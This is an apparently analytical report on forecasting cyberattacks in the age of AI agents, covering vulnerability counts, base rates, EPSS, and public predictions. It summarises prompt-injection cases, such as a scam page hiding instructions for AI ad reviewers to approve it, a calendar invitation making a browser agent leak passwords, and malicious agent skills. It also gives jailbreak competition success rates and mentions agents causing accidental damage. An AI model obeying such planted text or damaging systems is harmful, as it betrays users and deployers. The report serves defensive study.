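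Some attempts clearly had a criminal purpose. Check Point Research cites ten verified web injections aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. Proofpoint describes a scam page with hidden instructions telling AI advertising reviewers to approve it. Criminals also publish harmful add-ons for agents, called skills, though each is only an attempted attack until someone installs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories and found thousands that were outright malicious.

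In one controlled demonstration of what attackers could do next, a calendar invitation caused Perplexity's Comet browser to reveal a user's saved passwords. Neither this test nor the fake-news study involved a real victim, so they are evidence of how often attacks could succeed but not of how often criminals try them.

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed total for money lost to prompt injection. Losses could be well above zero, because victims often keep quiet and an agent's owner may not realise that an email caused the agent to leak a file. But Proofpoint wrote in July 2026 that most reports of prompt injection still came from researchers, not from attacks in the wild.

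### What AI does to attackers' costs

AI can change every term in the break-even formula, whether or not the target is an agent. Carlini and colleagues expected it to lower preparation costs by making simple flaws in obscure programs cheaper to find. They also expected it to raise the gain per victim, because a model can read through stolen files and identify the most valuable or embarrassing material.

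They tested part of this on half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. Language models cost roughly $60 to $100 and found more than 600, with over 95% correct. They estimated that the extra cost was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Models of the same ability have since become much cheaper, so the threshold is probably lower today.

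Mistakes also matter less to an attacker than to most users of AI. If 10% of the flaws a model reports don't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attacks can stay profitable at low success rates because each attempt costs so little. This is true as long as the average gain exceeds the cost per target, which includes computing and any stolen account or server the attacker loses when an attempt is detected.

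The patch tests described earlier have superseded the view, held by Carlini and colleagues in May 2025, that models were worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The results for OpenAI's Codex work out to about $140 per working exploit, though most of the exploits were against weakly protected programs.

Criminals have started to benefit too. Check Point Research found that a single developer had used AI to build VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack framework, in under a week. Its researchers had at first attributed the code to a team working for months. The administrator of a ransomware group called The Gentlemen built a management tool in three days, but warned other members that "you still need to understand what you are doing". Sophos saw more criminals advertising for AI specialists in 2026, but only a limited number had made generative AI part of their toolkits.

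In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That fits what Check Point Research had described in July. Most of the techniques were familiar, but AI let attackers finish within minutes work that once took an expert hours or days, and with far less money and skill. Criminals mostly abused commercial models, sometimes through stolen accounts, because the open models they ran themselves performed worse and needed expensive hardware.

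VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year are much less alarming. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck considers close to the general rate of 1.4%. They had exploited just one of the 126 published CVEs from Glasswing.

But the comparison with 1.4% isn't fair, because that ratio includes attacks on old flaws, while most of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for a few months at most. About 0.6% of all flaws published in the half-year came under attack within a month, so attackers may have used AI-discovered flaws about twice as often as other flaws of a similar age. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. AI searches also often cover software that attackers already favour, such as Windows and Linux. The data therefore can't show whether the AI-discovered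 flaws were more dangerous.

VulnCheck's result and the British agency's warning are also about different things. Defenders and researchers found and reported most of the 1,061 flaws. A flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret wouldn't be among them. The figures also stop in June. CyberScoop points out that Glasswing began only in April, and that similar projects from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times as many as June's, the previous record.

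VulnCheck also counts each exploited flaw once, however many attacks use it. If AI lets a criminal try a three-year-old flaw on 100,000 companies instead of 1,000, the number of victims may rise steeply while its count of newly exploited flaws stays the same. A work-averse attacker would probably use AI this way first, since running an old exploit against more targets takes less effort than building a new one.

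## Turning software history into a forecast

A count of exploited flaws can stay level while the number of victims rises, so a forecaster has to decide what to count before anything else. The usual method then has three more steps. The forecaster picks a group of past cases that resemble the new one (a comparison group), finds how often the event happened in that group (the base rate), and adjusts for stated differences. For the number of flaws that attackers will exploit, this comes to

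$$E = N \times s \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of flaws people disclose, $s$ is the share exploited in the comparison group, and $a$ is the adjustment. With 600 flaws, a share of 1% and an adjustment of 1.5, the forecast is nine. Writing down the reason for the 1.5 lets other people dispute it, and makes double counting easier to spot. "More companies use agents" and "attackers are more interested in agents", for example, are largely the same difference.

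### Choosing a comparison group

| Comparison group | What it shares with agents | What it suggests for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Strangers' text can turn into commands, and many small teams build their own | The same few mistakes recur for a decade or more, until safe defaults spread |
| Browsers | They read strangers' pages while logged in to the user's accounts | New flaws keep appearing, but updates reach most users within weeks |
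| Internet-connected devices | Owners install them and forget them | Attackers can use old flaws for years |
| Cloud services | The provider fixes the code for everyone, but customers set permissions | Code flaws close quickly and bad settings last |
| Spam and malware filters | A trained system judges hostile input that attackers can reword | The success rate falls and rises but never reaches zero |

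A newly found attack on an agent might keep working for weeks if agents follow the history of browsers, or for years if they follow that of neglected devices. If they follow the history of filters, the attack may never stop working completely.

No single group fits a whole agent. Browsers and cloud services are good guides to code flaws in a hosted agent, but a copy of OpenClaw on a forgotten laptop is closer to an old router. Filters are the best match of the five for an agent's tendency to obey hostile emails, because their developers also have no faulty line of code to correct. They are a guide to how the success rate of attacks will change, but not to the losses. A spam filter that lets through one message in a hundred is annoying, while an agent that obeys one hostile email in a hundred might send out private files.

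Rates also vary widely within a group. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) gives the number of CVEs for each supplier over roughly the past year, and how many were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by September. The last column multiplies the share of each supplier's CVEs on that list by OpenClaw's 581 CVEs.

| Supplier | CVEs | On CISA's list | Forecast for OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
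| Cisco | 247 | 12 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 2,321 | 29 | 7 |
| Apple | 738 | 6 | 5 |
| Linux | 6,708 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Mozilla | 476 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenda | 365 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco and Tenda both make routers, but Cisco's record gives a forecast of 28 and Tenda's gives zero. Exploitation is just as uneven among web applications. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) counts 163 newly exploited flaws in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, which is a third of VulnCheck's total for the half-year. Three sites that share sample code for small web applications had almost 1,200 CVEs in SOCRadar's data, but none were on CISA's list. Attackers want programs that many organisations run, so a good comparison group has to match the number and value of the targets as well as the technology.

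None of OpenClaw's 581 flaws actually appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws. A share above about 0.5% is therefore unlikely, which seems to rule out rates as high as those for Cisco, Microsoft and Apple. But many of the OpenClaw flaws were only a few months old, and CISA's list had missed half of the exploited Langflow flaws. A forecaster who started from Langflow instead of OpenClaw would expect far more attacks on agent frameworks.

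The base rate also depends on who is counting. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted 127 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in 2025. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 of the year's new CVEs as exploited, and Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* gives 446. VulnCheck's total rises to 884 if it includes older flaws that attackers first used in 2025. Divided by about 48,000 CVEs, these counts give base rates from 0.3% to 1.8%. A forecaster can use any of these rates, as long as they measure the outcome with the same source's count.

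### FIRST's yearly forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. Its forecasts are a useful test because they include numbers, ranges and dates.

| Forecast | Central estimate | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000 to 50,000 | 47,801 to 49,972, depending on the count |
| For 2026, made in February | 59,427 | 30,012 to 117,673 | 109,348 by 5 December |
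| For 2026, revised in June | About 66,000 | | 109,348 by 5 December |

The 2025 estimate from FIRST (2025) was a little low. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports FIRST's tally as 49,972, which passed the top of the forecast range on the last day of the year. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to 47,801, which is comfortably inside the range. Whether the forecast narrowly missed or clearly succeeded depends on the source, so the forecaster should choose one beforehand.

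For 2026, FIRST switched to a model with a much wider, lopsided range because the count was more likely to rise than fall. Éireann Leverett, who leads its forecasting team, put the chance of more than 118,000 CVEs at 10%. The year's total will probably exceed 118,000. At November's pace, it would pass the top of FIRST's range around 20 December and finish near 124,000.

An outcome in the top tenth of a forecast's distribution should happen about one year in ten, so a single one doesn't show that the forecast was bad. It is more worrying that the central estimate has been too low three years running. DIGIT notes that FIRST's forecast for 2024 was also too low, by more than 6,000.

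The June revision raised the estimate, but not by nearly enough. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the revision, reporting that CVEs were running more than 46% above the original forecast and heading for roughly 66,000. Its figures come from Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). The 46% is misleading because Gamblin compared the January to April count with a monthly model that totalled only 43,757 for the year, not with FIRST's published median of 59,427. A third of that median is 19,809, and the actual count was 20,293, so the published forecast was almost exactly on course through April.

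Gamblin then fitted a new model to daily counts up to the end of April. The method, exponential smoothing, extends recent levels and trends into the future. The model predicted 5,593 CVEs for November, but the actual number was 17,223.

The explanation was reasonable in May, because GitHub had published 4,313 CVEs in four months, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by giving CVE numbers to existing advisories. Gamblin expected this growth to level off once GitHub had worked through the old advisories, and warned that the total could be lower than the model predicted. He also expected AI-assisted searches to matter more in the second half of the year, but a model fitted to past counts could not include that. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of the increase to AI-assisted searches (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

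A statistical model can forecast well in a calmer year. SC Media (2025) reports that in mid-2025 the CVEForecast project predicted 46,886 CVEs for that year. The prediction was within 2% of Epoch AI's count. But forecasters can't easily tell when a calm period is about to end.

The best published guess for 2026 may have come from an argument instead of a model. In the spring, KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster* predicted a total above 100,000 because people were using AI to write far more code. Each part of a prediction like this needs a separate score, and the total was right. The claim that most would be zero-days can't be, at least in the usual sense of the term, because attackers exploit only a small percentage of CVEs. The explanation about AI-written code may also be partly wrong, if most of the increase comes from searching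 for vulnerabilities rather than from new code.

Even a perfect forecast of CVEs would not be a forecast of attacks. Gamblin expected fewer than 1% of the extra CVEs from GitHub and VulnCheck to need urgent action, but a small share of a much larger total can still mean many more exploited flaws. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited flaws to new CVEs was still about 1.4% in November. At 100,000 CVEs, that ratio implies roughly 1,400 newly exploited flaws, almost 60% more than in all of 2025. Google's count of 141 in the first eight months is about two-thirds above its 2025 rate. The two organisations use different definitions, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the increase is real.

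### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days, instead of forecasting yearly totals. The model learns from past cases which features are associated with attacks, such as the type of flaw, published exploit code and online discussion. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes the model's growth from 16 variables, few enough for a spreadsheet, to about 1,500 in the third version.

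EPSS's developers compared it with a common rule of fixing every flaw that has a severity score of 7 or more. They set EPSS's threshold so that both methods caught roughly the same share of the flaws attacked in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws caught | Share of fixes that were for attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
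| EPSS, fourth version | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Of about 239,000 flaws, the severity rule selects about 121,000 and EPSS about 14,000. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scores 0.633 for how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data, and random guessing would score about 0.025. These results are strong evidence that past attacks help predict future ones, although the developers are reporting on their own product.

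A good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. One way to test the probabilities would be to take all the flaws that EPSS gave a 10% chance and check whether attackers used about 10% of them. The developers say they improved the accuracy of the probabilities too, but the announcement includes no figures for it.

EPSS also defines exploitation differently from VulnCheck, so its probabilities can't be compared directly with VulnCheck's 1.4%. EPSS's developers collect evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, far more than the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in a year, because they count old flaws every month that somebody tries to exploit them.

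An agent's owner can use EPSS today for ordinary code flaws and for model-mediated flaws that have CVE numbers. It may be less accurate for the second kind, because there are few past examples to train it on. Even on familiar software, the accuracy of EPSS's third version fell slightly over two years. EPSS does not score model weaknesses without CVE numbers, however often attackers use them.

### Extrapolating to −13 days

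Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 5 days in 2023, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. In *The Vulnerability Curve Bent With the AI Curve*, Chaddha (2026) projects −13 days for 2026, which continues the fall of six days a year. But a linear trend through all the values that Chaddha lists since 2018 gives about −23 days for 2026. The 2023 figure also leaves out 15 outliers. With them it would be 47 days, and the linear trend from 2023 to 2025 would give −41 days for 2026.

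A better-fitting curve wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that each year's mean comes from a different mix of zero-days and patched flaws. In this invented example, attackers get faster and the mean goes up:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 70, attacked 16 days before the patch | 70, attacked 16 days before the patch |
| Patched flaws | 30, attacked 14 days after the patch | 60, attacked 7 days after the patch |
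| Mean time to exploit | −7.0 days | −5.4 days |

In the second year, attackers exploit twice as many patched flaws and take half as long to reach each one. Defenders are worse off, but anyone looking only at the mean would think attackers had slowed down.

Something like this may be happening in 2026. Google attributes this year's rise in exploited vulnerabilities mainly to attackers using patched flaws quickly, not to a surge in zero-days. If Mandiant's sample has changed in the same way, its mean could end up well above −13 even though attacks on patched flaws have become faster. A more useful forecast would follow a fixed group of flaws, such as all those patched in a given month, and predict the share that attackers use within seven days and within 30.

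### Public predictions about agents

Predictions of serious security failures involving agents are common, but few are precise enough to score.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: an agent deployment causes a public breach and staff lose their jobs | October 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Willison: a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet due |
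| Manifold: an AI agent does serious damage to the large company using it | By April 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Manifold: a leading open model reliably withstands jailbreaks and prompt injection | Before 2026 | First date 1 January 2026 | Did not happen by the first date |
| Gartner: 25% of breaches involve agents | Late 2024, reworded in June 2026 | 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast in Forrester's *Predictions 2026* is correct only if there is both a public breach and dismissals. SecurityBrief's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) mentions only the breach, so the press could count a breach without dismissals as a correct forecast even though it wouldn't meet Forrester's wording. Forrester also doesn't define how large a part the agent must play in the breach.

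Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, expects a disaster because people keep giving coding agents broad access and get used to nothing going wrong. The worst version would be a prompt injection that spreads by adding itself to the software packages its victims publish. Willison admits to having made a similar prediction every six months and been wrong each time. This record doesn't necessarily discredit the warnings, because if the true chance were 20% in each half-year, five misses in a row would still happen about a third of the time. But Willison didn't give probabilities, so nobody can tell whether these were reasonable warnings about an unlikely event or repeated overconfidence.

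On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the question *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April. For a "yes", the company must be worth over $10 billion, and insiders must have switched on the agent without meaning any harm. An accidental deletion would count, so the question isn't purely about attacks. Very little was bet, so 21% is closer to a few people's opinion than to a market price.

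Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* is more relevant to model weaknesses. Traders gave a 22% chance that such a system would exist by January 2026, rising to 51% a year later and 83% by 2030. The first date passed without one, since researchers were still publishing successful attacks on leading models at the end of 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The 22% forecast scores 0.22², or about 0.05. A perfect score is 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One result isn't enough to judge the traders' accuracy. The second date is four weeks away, and 51% looks much too high given how attacks on models have gone this year.

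Gartner has changed what its prediction covers. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reports the prediction as 25% of enterprise breaches coming from the abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders. In June, Gartner (2026) again predicted 25% by 2028, but for breaches through "agent-based attack surfaces" that result from poor machine identities and missing policy controls. The same breach could count under one version and not the other. In April, Gartner (2026) also predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Including a baseline is an improvement, but someone outside Gartner would need to know what counts as minor and which applications to survey to check the result.

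Other forecasters have shown how to avoid these disputes. RAND's question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries lists the 19 countries that qualify and specifies that an attack on Spain or Poland would not count. State of AI predicted an emergency international meeting in response to a deepfake or an attack by an agent, and decided that a scheduled debate on the subject didn't qualify. Both rules prevent a forecaster from widening the definition once the result is known.

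### Three forecasts that somebody could score

The table gives a separate forecast for each kind of flaw, because a single forecast for "attacks on agents" would mix flaws that people fix and count differently. All the probabilities and ranges are illustrative.

| | Ordinary code flaws | Model-mediated flaws | Model weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Newly exploited flaws in AI products, January to June 2027 | Share of fixes from January to June 2027 that someone bypasses within six months | Whether any model survives 20,000 attempts in a public injection competition |
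| Data source | VulnCheck's list | GitHub's advisory database | The organisers' published results |
| Resolution date | 30 September 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Illustrative forecast | 35, with an 80% chance of 20 to 70 | 8%, with an 80% chance of 2% to 18% | 10% chance |
| Most informative observation | VulnCheck's count for the second half of 2026 | A search for second routes around a random sample of 2026 fixes | A large adaptive test of a newer model |

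A forecast for ordinary code flaws can start from the 28 AI-product flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. If that number grows by 10% per half-year, as VulnCheck's whole list did, it will be about 34 in the first half of 2027. If it grows by two-thirds in a year, as Google's count did, it will be about 47. Some of these flaws may be model-mediated, so the forecaster should apply Ma and colleagues' test to each one and count only those that attackers can exploit without the model, which lowers the estimate to around 35. If VulnCheck reports 60 for the second half of 2026, the estimate should roughly double, unless the company has merely put out more decoys. To allow for that, the forecaster could also record how many of the flaws were in products VulnCheck was already watching.

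For model-mediated flaws, it is better to forecast how often fixes fail than how many attacks occur, because confirmed attacks are still scarce. About 3% of fixes in ordinary open-source software are incomplete. Model-mediated flaws seem harder to repair, so the estimate for them should be higher, but the 8% figure is a guess. Testing it requires a large enough sample of fixes, and two people should sort the flaws by kind before they know which fixes failed. If the true rate were 3%, five or more bypasses in 50 fixes would occur only about 2% of the time, so five would be good evidence that these repairs are worse, while one or two would be weak evidence either way.

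The forecast for model weaknesses starts from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, with about 21,000 attempts per model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, succeeded 0.5% of the time, or roughly 100 times. Because attackers need only one success, a model would need a rate of about 0.0035%, more than 140 times lower, to have an even chance of withstanding 20,000 independent attempts. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by a factor of 2.75, and about five improvements of that size would bring 0.5% down to 0.0035%. Developers have already released several newer models since Opus 4.5, so reaching that rate by the end of 2027 is possible, but attackers will improve too.

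The organisers would have to run the models without outside filters, since the question is about the model, not the product around it. They would also need new scenarios that developers couldn't have trained on. If nobody holds a suitable competition by the deadline, the forecaster should treat the question as void, not as a success. A newer model that withstood several thousand attempts by people who had studied its defences would justify raising the 10% estimate considerably. If an old trick, such as presenting the task as a simulation, still worked on it, the estimate should drop close to zero.
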